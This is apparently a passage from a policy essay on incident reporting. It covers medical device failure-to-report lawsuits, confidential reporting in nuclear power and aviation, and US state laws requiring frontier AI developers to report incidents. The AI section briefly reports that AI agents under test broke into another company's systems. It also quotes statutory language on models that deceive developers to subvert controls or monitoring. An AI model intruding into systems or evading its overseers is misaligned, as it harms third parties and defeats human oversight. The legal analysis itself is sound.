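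In *Hughes v. Boston Scientific Corporation*, Judge Davis (2011) held for the Fifth Circuit that Hughes could sue the manufacturer for withholding reports from the FDA. He assumed that Mississippi law required manufacturers to give reasonable warnings about their products. The FDA publishes the reports it receives, and doctors and medical journals rely on them, so a jury could find that withholding reports breached that duty. He thought *Buckman* did not apply because Hughes was using the federal violation to prove breach of a state duty.

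Boston Scientific objected that the FDA had never formally found a violation. Davis replied that a patient did not need such a finding. The company also pointed out that it had described its rule to the FDA in its annual reports from 2002 and in a 2004 letter, but the court refused to treat the agency's silence as approval.

The Ninth Circuit reached the same result two years later in a case about a Medtronic pump that delivers pain medication into the spine. Richard Stengel received one in 2000, and in 2005 it left him permanently paraplegic. In late 2006 and early 2007, FDA inspectors found that Medtronic had known of certain risks and had not reported them. The company wrote to doctors in January 2008 and recalled the device that March. Writing for eleven judges in *Stengel v. Medtronic, Inc*, Judge Fletcher (2013) relied on Arizona's general duty of reasonable care. Arizona law also let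 a manufacturer meet its duty by warning a third party, if it had reasonable assurance that the information would reach the people at risk. Fletcher thought the FDA could be such a third party.

### The decisions against patients

The Eighth Circuit had decided differently in 2010. Patients with Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart, alleged that the company had filed its reports late and told the FDA too little. The court called this an attempt by private parties to enforce the federal statute, which *Buckman* forbids. Fletcher argued that the Eighth Circuit had never considered a state duty that matched the federal one, so the two decisions did not conflict. Trial judges in Minnesota, which is in the Eighth Circuit, have read its decision as a general bar on such claims.

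In *Mink v. Smith & Nephew* (2017), a hip implant case, the Eleventh Circuit compared a failure to report with the fraud in *Buckman*. In both cases, a company had not told the FDA something that federal law required it to disclose. The company owed that duty to the FDA, and state tort law had not traditionally dealt with such disclosures.

Arizona's highest court then rejected *Stengel*'s account of Arizona law. Raymond Conklin, who had a later model of the same Medtronic pump, alleged that it gave him an overdose in 2013 and that the FDA had already written to Medtronic about its failure to report. Justice Pelander (2018), in *Conklin v. Medtronic*, accepted for the sake of argument that a report to the FDA might count as a warning. But Arizona lets a manufacturer warn patients through doctors and other health-care providers, and the FDA is neither. Only federal law required a manufacturer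 to warn the agency, so only the federal government could enforce the duty.

Pigott and Tabura (2019) write in *Conklin v. Medtronic, Inc* that the Arizona court "effectively invalidated" *Stengel*. That is true for Arizona, but *Stengel* still matters in other western states whose law recognises a duty to report, such as California, where appeal courts have recognised one.

The courts disagree mainly about how closely the state duty has to resemble the federal one. Judge Watford, joined by six colleagues in a separate opinion in *Stengel*, thought a general duty to warn users was enough, because a company that hides failures from the FDA also misleads the people who use the device. Pelander looked for a state duty to report to the FDA and found none. Pelander's court has final authority over what Arizona law requires of manufacturers, but its conclusion does not necessarily apply in a state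 that requires such reports.

Bexis (2025), who writes for lawyers defending manufacturers, would bar the claim even there. Bexis reasons that the Supreme Court in *Buckman* called the federal rules a "critical element" of the patients' case, and that every failure-to-report claim depends on the FDA's reporting rule. That reasoning would bar every parallel claim, since they all depend on a violation of federal law, but *Riegel* expressly allows states to award damages for such violations.

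### The split in 2026

Eight years after *Conklin*, the Supreme Court has not settled the question for devices. The positions below come mostly from Bexis's survey of the case law.

| Can a patient sue over a failure to report to the FDA? | Federal appeals courts | State courts |
|---|---|---|
| No | Sixth, Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits | Supreme courts of Arizona and New Jersey |
| Yes, if state law recognises the duty | Second, Fifth and Ninth Circuits | Connecticut's Supreme Court; intermediate courts in California, Minnesota and Missouri |
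| Not decided for devices | First, Third, Fourth, Seventh and D.C. Circuits | |

In Minnesota and Missouri, the outcome appears to depend on whether a case is in federal or state court, because the Eighth Circuit's decision binds federal judges there but not state ones. The Third Circuit has not ruled on devices, but in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2018) it also relied on *Buckman* to reject a claim that a manufacturer had failed to report to the FAA. Families of air crash victims may therefore face the same obstacle.

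*Hughes* has lost some of its force because it only assumed what Mississippi law required. In 2019 a federal judge in Mississippi found that changes in the state's law had undermined that assumption. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas, which the Fifth Circuit also covers, dismissed a failure-to-report claim because under Texas law manufacturers have a duty to warn consumers, not the FDA.

Trial judges still disagree, sometimes within the same court system. A federal court in Maryland barred such a claim on 15 May 2026 and allowed another six days later. In March 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky dismissed Ronald Luckey's claims over an Abbott heart valve (Bloomberg Law, *Abbott Labs Eludes Kentucky State-Law Claims in Heart Valve Suit*, 2026). Bexis openly leaves out some rulings against manufacturers, so the length of that list of dismissals is weak evidence of patients' chances in court.

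Connecticut is now the most promising place for these suits. Its Supreme Court recognised the duty in a case about an artificial eye lens, and in 2022 the Second Circuit held that federal law did not displace it. In August 2026 a Connecticut judge let women injured by Filshie clips, a birth control device, pursue claims that the company had not reported problems to the FDA, according to Law360's *Mealey's Drugs & Devices* (2026). The judge dismissed their claims about the clip's design. That November a Connecticut judge refused to end six women's failure-to-warn claims before trial (Keller, 2026, *Birth Control Clip Maker Must Face Injury Case Trial*).

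A 2026 Supreme Court decision on pesticides, *Monsanto v. Durnell*, may make it harder to demand direct warnings. The Court held that federal law bars a claim that a pesticide should have carried a cancer warning beyond its approved label. The Second Circuit has since called the decision consistent with its own reading of the food and drug statute, according to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Delivers A Mixed Verdict On Phenylephrine Preemption*. The law firm Reed Smith emphasises that the Court relied on *Riegel* and refused to let new safety information reopen the question of what an approved label should say. But a patient who sues over a missing FDA report is not asking for a different label, so *Durnell* does not settle that claim.

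### From a missing report to an injured patient

A patient who overcomes preemption must still prove that the missing report caused the injury. Watford called this a hurdle that exists only because the patient cannot base the claim on a failure to warn doctors directly. In a claim of that kind, Stengel would have had to prove what his doctors would have done with a letter from Medtronic. Because his claim concerned reports to the FDA, he had to prove four steps.

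**The patient must show that the manufacturer would have filed the report in time.** This requires identifying earlier failures that met the FDA's reporting test and happened long enough before the injury. Hughes's expert, a former FDA official, said the company should have reported more of the burns. Patients usually need the company's internal files to show this, and a court may dismiss the case before they can see them.

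The FDA can choose whether to publish a report, because its rules say only that it "may" make one public. Until 2019, companies also properly reported some incidents in summaries that the FDA kept hidden, so doctors could not find them.

A patient's doctor might not have read a report even if the manufacturer had filed it, because the FDA puts reports in a database and does not send them to doctors. Pelander saw this as one reason a manufacturer could not be reasonably sure that its reports would reach patients. Hughes had evidence that doctors and medical journals used the database, which shows that her doctor could have learned of the burns but not that he would have.

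Hughes argued that if all the burns had been reported, her doctor would not have recommended the device and she would not have agreed to it. A doctor who saw 300 burn reports in the database instead of 53 might have chosen another treatment, or might have thought 300 a small number for a common procedure. The reports may be incomplete or unverified, and they do not show how many patients used the device safely. The Fifth Circuit left the trial court to consider whether the doctor would have changed the treatment.

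The patient is most likely to fail at proving the third step. A patient can use expert evidence and company records to prove what the manufacturer should have filed, and can often show that the FDA published similar reports. But few doctors search the database before each procedure, and a doctor who never searched it cannot easily say that one more report would have mattered. The patient must also show that the whole sequence was more likely than not. If the last three steps each had a 70% chance, assuming the one before had happened, the chance of all three would be about 34%.

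Hughes made two arguments that did not depend on what her doctor read. She argued that if the FDA had received full reports, it would have taken some action, such as removing the device from the market, or the device's label would have warned of burns. Davis rejected the first argument as speculation and the second because it would have required a jury to second-guess a label that the FDA had approved.

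The problem is different for someone who already has an implant. Stengel's doctors had implanted the pump more than four years before it paralysed him. His lawyers would have had to show that a report during that time would have led the doctors to remove it, or at least to recognise the danger sooner.

### Guidant's defibrillators

The government does not have to prove any of this when it prosecutes, because the offence is failing to report or making a false report.

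Guidant made implanted defibrillators, which give the heart an electric shock when its rhythm becomes dangerous. In 2002 it learned that one model, the Ventak Prizm 2, could short-circuit and fail to deliver the shock. It corrected the design but kept selling devices it had already made, and it did not tell doctors about the fault. In March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with a Prizm 2, died during a cycling trip in Utah. His doctors, Barry Maron and Robert Hauser, discovered that Guidant knew of about two dozen similar failures. Guidant told them it did not plan to alert other doctors. It alerted them that May, as *The New York Times* was about to publish the story, and recalled the devices in June.

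In February 2010 the Justice Department charged Guidant, by then part of Boston Scientific, with two misdemeanours: making false and misleading statements to the FDA about its changes to the Prizm 2, and failing to tell the agency promptly about a correction to another defibrillator, the Contak Renewal, which could also short-circuit. Guidant pleaded guilty that April, but Judge Donovan Frank rejected the plea agreement, partly because it did not put the company on probation. He accepted a revised agreement in January 2011. Guidant paid a fine of about $254 million, forfeited about $42 million and received three years' probation, but the government charged no individuals.

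Boston Scientific had already agreed in 2007 to pay up to $240 million to settle thousands of patients' claims. The timing helped the patients, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel* a few months later made such suits much harder to win.

EndoVascular Technologies, a Guidant subsidiary, had hidden far more reports. It told the FDA about 172 malfunctions of a device for repairing weakened arteries but withheld reports of more than 2,600 others. Employees alerted the agency in an anonymous letter. In 2003 EndoVascular pleaded guilty to ten felonies over the device and agreed to pay $92.4 million.

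### Olympus's duodenoscopes

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube with a camera that doctors pass through the mouth to treat the bile ducts and pancreas. Hospitals clean it between patients. The tip of Olympus's TJF-Q180V had small spaces where bacteria could survive the cleaning. In 2012 a hospital in Rotterdam linked the scope to infections in about 22 patients, and an independent expert found that the tip's design could make it hard to clean.

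In January 2013, Olympus sent its European customers a safety notice about a scope that American hospitals also used. When its American staff asked whether to tell those hospitals too, a manager in Tokyo answered that they did not need to contact every user. American hospitals went without the notice for two more years.

On 10 December 2018 Olympus Medical Systems, the Japanese company that made the scope, pleaded guilty in New Jersey to three counts of distributing misbranded devices. Under federal law a device is misbranded if its manufacturer has not filed the required reports on it, so each shipment to a hospital can be an offence. The company admitted that it had not properly reported three groups of European infections to the FDA in 2012 and 2013. It paid an $80 million fine and forfeited $5 million. Hisao Yabe, the former executive responsible for its regulatory reports, pleaded guilty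 to one count.

### The Seattle hospital's suit

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle was one of the American hospitals that had not received the notice. Between 2012 and 2014, at least 39 of its patients caught drug-resistant infections linked to the scopes. Eighteen of them died, though many were already seriously ill. The widow of one patient, Richard Bigler, sued Olympus and the hospital, and the hospital brought its own claim against Olympus.

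In July 2017 a jury found that Olympus had not adequately warned the hospital and ordered the company to pay it $6.6 million. The jury did not find the scope's design defective. It also ordered the hospital to pay Bigler's family $1 million.

This type of scope did not require premarket approval, so the hospital's claim did not have to fit the narrow gap between *Buckman* and *Riegel*. The hospital could rely on a manufacturer's duty to warn hospitals directly, which Washington's Supreme Court had confirmed five months earlier. That made causation much simpler, because the jury had to consider what the hospital would have done with a warning from Olympus, rather than guess whether someone there would have found a report of a Dutch infection in an American database. A hospital with the same complaint about an implanted defibrillator would probably have lost on preemption.

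### Which route reached the withheld reports

Federal enforcement, mainly through FDA inspections and instructions, has been the most reliable way to get withheld reports disclosed. Boston Scientific began reporting many more burns after the agency directed it to, and Medtronic wrote to doctors after an inspection and a warning letter. Neither result depended on what a particular doctor would have read.

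But the FDA can be slow. For six years, Boston Scientific's annual reports described its rule for leaving out burns before the agency told the company to stop. The FDA inspected Medtronic after Stengel was paralysed, and if Conklin's allegations are true, the company again failed to report after its first warning.

Prosecutors can obtain far larger penalties, but other people usually discover the unreported problems first. Guidant pleaded guilty almost five years after two doctors and a newspaper exposed its defibrillator fault, and Olympus pleaded guilty nearly four years after the American outbreaks became public. By then most hospitals knew of the danger, so the prosecutions could only discourage other companies from staying silent. Private suits have occasionally won money for a hospital or a patient, but they begin after an injury. For the highest-risk devices, most federal appeals courts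 that have decided the question do not allow claims over a failure to report.

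## Sharing reports between operators in confidence

Regulators and courts often deal with a missing report only after an injury. Nuclear utilities and airlines have set up their own channels, through which operators can share reports without an agency's order or a lawsuit. These channels depend on confidentiality, because people describe their own mistakes more openly if the public, the regulator or an opposing lawyer can't read what they write. A report kept from the public can still go to every plant or airline that needs it.

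### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island, when the Kemeny Commission urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that INPO has no legal authority over its members and relies on peer pressure and shared experience.

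INPO's staff screen events at nuclear plants for significance and select those that could happen elsewhere, so they can see patterns that a single plant would miss. In February 1990 INPO sent out a report on problems with one type of low-pressure relief valve. NRC staff had noticed wrong settings on these valves at three plants, none of which had a duty to look for the fault at the other two.

An event's ranking determines what kind of report the plants receive. The D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1991) lists three kinds that INPO then used. A reminder described a minor operating or maintenance problem and how the plant had corrected it. For a significant event, INPO wrote a report that described what happened, gave the possible causes and effects, and included INPO's analysis. For some significant events, INPO also wrote a longer follow-up with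 recommendations to all utilities on design, construction and operation. INPO now uses numbered levels, with Level 1 for the most serious events.

INPO's analysts also ask working-level employees who know about the event to comment on it. The 1977 Davis-Besse report left out the crew's error, which an outside analyst might have noticed.

INPO sends its event reports to all its members, to an insurer that the utilities own, and to the NRC. Equipment suppliers get the reports that mention their products, and contractors get those they need for repairs. Everyone who receives a report agrees not to pass it on without INPO's consent.

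INPO teams then visit each plant, about every 17 months at the time of GAO's report, to check how well it runs and what it has done about earlier recommendations. Before such visits, Utilities Service Alliance, a group of nuclear utilities, sent its own team to member stations to check their work on a Level 1 report from 2017, so that INPO would not grade any recommendation unsatisfactory. The effort shows that plants take the grade seriously, though a plant can prepare for an inspection without changing much else. At Three Mile Island, nobody outside the company checked whether the crew had learned anything from the Davis-Besse report.

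INPO does not issue reports especially quickly. A maintenance crew at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina caused a loss of power in June 1989, and INPO reported it on 27 September. The Davis-Besse report also took between three and four months to reach Three Mile Island's owners. But INPO adds an analysis of what the event means for other plants, and later asks them what they did about it.

**Why plants comply.** The utilities gave INPO ways to pressure them because, as the NRC describes their reasoning, "all nuclear utilities are affected by the action of any one". After an accident at one plant, the public and the regulator may lose confidence in all of them. INPO grades the plants, and the chief executives learn one another's results at an annual conference, according to the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.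 A bad grade can therefore embarrass a chief executive. It can also raise the utility's insurance premiums, because the utilities' insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's evaluations when it sets them.

American utilities mostly served separate territories when they founded INPO, so they gave up little by helping one another. AI developers compete directly, and antitrust law affects what they can share under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

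### Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC

INPO began voluntarily sending its event reports to the NRC in 1982. This put their confidentiality at risk because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and "commercial or financial information" that a person has given the government and that is "privileged or confidential". In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, asked the NRC for the reports. The NRC refused and the group sued.

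Under a 1974 precedent, *National Parks*, business information was confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The litigation lasted eight years. A trial judge ruled for the NRC twice, and each time a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sent the case back for more evidence of harm.

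The full court then reheard the case en banc and, on 21 August 1992, ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. According to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), the majority kept the *National Parks* test for information that a company must give the government, but held that information given voluntarily is confidential if the company "would not customarily release" it to the public. The majority reasoned that companies may stop volunteering information if the government publishes it.

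The four dissenting judges thought this rule conflicted with precedent and with FOIA's main purpose of disclosure, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a summary in an environmental law journal. They also objected that the rule ignored the kind of information requested. It treated a request about nuclear plant safety the same as a request for a company's sales figures.

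The NRC could have demanded the reports by regulation or subpoena. The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) explains that this power made no difference because the agency had not used it. The NRC therefore had a reason not to use it, since compulsory reports would have fallen under the older test, and utilities with few competitors might have struggled to show competitive harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993.

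### What Argus Leader changed

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The lower courts ordered disclosure because the harm to the shops' competitive position would not be "substantial". The Supreme Court reversed, holding that information can be "confidential" even if disclosing it would not cause such harm. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too.

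The Court saw no good reason to define "confidential" differently for information submitted voluntarily and information the government requires. INPO's reports would still count as confidential, since INPO restricts them and the NRC has agreed to protect them. The NRC could probably now require INPO to submit the reports and still withhold them from the public, if it promised to keep them secret.

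The Court did not decide whether information loses its protection if the government doesn't promise to keep it confidential. That matters for compulsory reports, because agencies often demand them without making that promise. A nuclear plant could hardly claim confidentiality for a licensee event report, which the NRC publishes. FOIA applies only to federal agencies, so state law governs the confidentiality of AI reports filed with states.

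Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but does not itself require it to. Since 2016, FOIA has allowed agencies to withhold exempt records only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The newspaper made its request before that change.

### Secret from the public, or from other plants

In *Critical Mass*, INPO said only that it would stop voluntarily giving its safety reports to the NRC if the public could read them. It never claimed that it would stop writing the reports or sending them to its members, and the decision did not let anyone keep a safety report from another nuclear plant.

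But confidential alerts to operators can replace notices that the NRC would have made public. GAO found that the NRC had dropped about 12 planned information notices over two years because INPO had already alerted the industry. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so it dropped roughly one in sixteen of those it had planned. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless, mainly so that the public could see them.

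There is now another reason to follow that advice. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO membership is voluntary and that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join. If the NRC sends nothing because INPO has already sent a report, a company outside INPO may not hear from either.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

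The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and so can't impose penalties, took over the reports. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator.

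Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can report safety incidents to NASA. Its analysts read the reports and, if one describes an urgent hazard, alert the FAA or others who can act on it. They return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with the date as proof of filing. Before adding a report to a public database, they also remove names and other details that could identify the people or airline involved, so other airlines can learn what happened without knowing who was involved.

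A reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report itself as evidence in an enforcement action. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend the licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
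- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names. The protection is therefore strongest for honest mistakes that hurt nobody, which no one else might ever report.

Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. People choose what to report, and the promise of protection may make them more likely to report an event if it could get them into trouble.

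### Whether lawyers can obtain the reports

Airlines also run their own programmes, in which employees report to a committee that usually includes the airline, the union and the FAA. Under 49 USC 40123, the FAA must not disclose voluntarily submitted safety information if it finds that disclosure would discourage such reports, that the reports help it do its job, and that secrecy is consistent with its safety duties. The statute restricts the FAA and agencies that get the information from it, but does not mention an airline that keeps its own copy. Trial courts have disagreed about whether crash victims can obtain that copy.

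An American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. The victims' families asked for the reports pilots had filed under the airline's safety reporting programme. In 1997 a federal court in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for the reports, so the airline could withhold them unless the families showed a strong enough need. The court feared that pilots would stop reporting if their reports could be used in a lawsuit.

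In August 2006 a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. In 2008 a federal court there refused to recognise a privilege for voluntary safety reports. Congress had protected these reports from disclosure by the FAA but not from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence.

*Lexington* fits the statute better, because Congress restricted disclosure only by the agencies, though it could have gone further. *Cali* takes more account of the pilot's view, since a promise of confidentiality reassures a pilot less if it ends when somebody sues. Neither decision binds other courts, so an airline cannot safely promise its pilots that a court will never order it to hand over their reports. It can ask the judge to have names removed from the reports and to limit who may read them.

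Congress gave hospitals clearer protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send reports to a patient safety organization, a body that analyses errors for many health-care providers. The material the hospital prepares for it is generally privileged in federal and state courts, although the original medical records are not. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2017 that the Act also does not protect reports that state law requires. A hospital could report a frozen infusion pump this way, but it does not have to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

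| Report | Other operators | Regulator | Public | Lawyers for an injured person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO event report | All members | NRC receives a copy | No | No special statutory privilege |
| NASA aviation report | Version without identities | Same version, except for crimes and accidents | Same version | Same version |
| Airline's own programme | If the airline shares it | FAA usually takes part | Generally no | Courts disagree |
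| Report to a patient safety organization | If shared, usually without identities | Generally no | Generally no | Generally no |

### Whether shared experience reduces accidents

The best evidence on near misses comes from *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016), which uses data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Its statistical model compares each airline's accident record with the same airline's record at other times, so that lasting differences between airlines, such as one always flying more difficult routes, don't affect the results.

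Airlines had fewer accidents after an accident, whether their own or another airline's. They also improved after near misses, but only when the danger was obvious. The danger at Davis-Besse would not have been obvious to most readers in 1978. Sending out more reports may therefore achieve little unless someone explains how the event could have ended.

The study does not show which airline read which report. Accidents are also rare, so a few can affect the results. An airline's improvement after another airline's crash might come from a new FAA order rather than from learning.

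*Learning by Accident?* (Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of unplanned reactor outages fell after Three Mile Island. These outages are not accidents, but they often begin with an equipment failure or a mistake. The finding is consistent with INPO having helped. But INPO started work at about the same time as the NRC tightened its rules and utilities changed their training. Nearly every plant experienced all three changes, so there was no comparable group of plants without INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's own lobby group, NEI, credits later improvements to the utilities' safety culture, the NRC and its focus on risk, as well as INPO.

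The evidence is firmer that several reporting channels catch more events than one. In a longer version of their paper, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that the FAA had already received from others. These figures measure how complete the reporting was, not whether it prevented collisions.

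### Whether confidentiality protects poor operators

Critics object that a confidential system lets a badly run plant hide its record from its neighbours, its investors and the voters who might want it closed. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for example, INPO criticised the management for years, as the political scientist Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), but the public did not see the criticisms and the company did not correct the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

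INPO told GAO that publication would make employees less candid, and that a utility worried about its reputation would defend itself and aim only to meet the legal minimum. It also said that publication would make INPO resemble a regulator. INPO's defenders can add that it eventually helped to change Peach Bottom. In early 1988 it sent the company a severe assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. But the NRC had already closed the plant by then, which suggests that peer pressure works better when a regulator backs it.

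Since 1990 the NRC's inspectors at each plant have had to read INPO's evaluations, which the public cannot see, and check that the utility has reported any significant safety issue. The inspectors may not keep copies or use the evaluations as a basis for regulatory action. These limits protect candour, but they mean the NRC must find its own evidence before it can act.

INPO's argument is more convincing for evaluations than for event reports. An evaluation judges a company's management, and the company's staff may well say less if a newspaper can print the result. An event report explains a fault that other plants may share, and much of the information is already public because plants must report many events to the NRC. INPO could publish a version of each event report without the plant's name or employees' comments, as NASA does for aviation. Some readers would still recognise the plant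 from the public record, but companies outside INPO could at least read the lesson.

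## Applying the AI incident laws to a real event

As of December 2026, California and the European Union require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report certain incidents to a government office. New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The laws give other developers no clear right to hear about an incident.

An early test of the laws came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California officials said OpenAI did not have to report the incident, but OpenAI did notify the European authorities.

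### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It therefore covers unreleased models as well as those on sale. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
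2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

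A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also be evading the control of its developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

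The deception clause is the only one that can cover a near miss, because the others require actual harm. Earlier versions of the bill were broader. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. One of them limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments added the words "death or bodily injury" to the clauses on model weights and loss of control.

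The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The statute requires little information. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office could ask for more, but the law does not require the developer to explain the cause or what it has done to prevent a repeat. A nuclear plant's licensee event report must contain far more. An AI report that met only California's minimum could be as unhelpful to another developer as the Davis-Besse report was to Three Mile Island's operators.

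Incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a competitor or journalist can't use the Act to obtain them. The exemption applies to the state's records and does not stop a developer from sharing its own account.

The Office of Emergency Services and the state's Attorney General "may" send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients does not include other developers or the companies that deploy the same model, and a court might read the list as complete. The office could perhaps still issue a general warning that left out the report, but nothing requires it to.

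Only the Attorney General can sue over a missing report, and only a developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a civil penalty, of at most $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report, but the statute sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place. If a court treated an AI model as a product, a developer that had reported properly to the state could still have a post-sale duty to warn its customers.

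### The annual summary

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The statute does not exempt this report from public records requests, so other developers should be able to read it.

Other developers may not learn much from the office's report. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a description of how a model escaped its controls could compromise several of these. Aggregation also works badly with small numbers. If the office reviewed one incident in a year, it would have to be vague to avoid identifying the developer. If it reviewed twenty, it could give totals by type, but engineers could not tell from those totals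 which safeguards had failed.

NASA's anonymous aviation reports are useful because each one still describes what happened. Other pilots would learn much less from a statement that pilots misunderstood 40 clearances in a year.

Another weakness is that an incident the office reviewed in February might not appear in a summary until the following January, by which time developers could have replaced the models involved.

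The summary could at least show whether developers are reporting anything. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether silence means no incident met the definition or a developer failed to report one.

### New York and Illinois

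The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gave the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act its final form, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act defines a critical safety incident the same way California does but sets a much shorter deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The developer therefore cannot delay the deadline by postponing its conclusion, whereas an American aircraft manufacturer can under the FAA's rule.

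Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which may share them with other government bodies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, even after they are shared. Starting in 2028, the office must also publish an annual report with anonymized and aggregated incident information and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The second category would let the office publish lessons from an incident without describing the incident itself.

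New York comes closest of the three states to providing for onward sharing. The Act lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". Because of the comma, this could mean plans for sharing incident information, or the information and the plans as separate items. On either reading, the office could try to write a rule that gets lessons to other developers, but it does not have to.

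The office will also know whom to contact. Every large frontier developer operating in New York must file a disclosure statement naming three contacts and update it when the details change. These contacts are there to answer the government's questions, but the office could use the same list to warn developers.

A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act creates no private right to sue, so a developer harmed by a fault that a competitor had failed to report could not claim damages under it.

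Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law's definitions closely follow those of California and New York. A developer must report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours of having grounds to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

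LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, lists annual government reports, an exemption from the state's Freedom of Information Act and yearly independent audits, but mentions no duty to notify other developers. The audits could help those developers indirectly, because the law has requirements for publishing the results, but warnings would spread slowly through yearly audits.

### What the European Union requires

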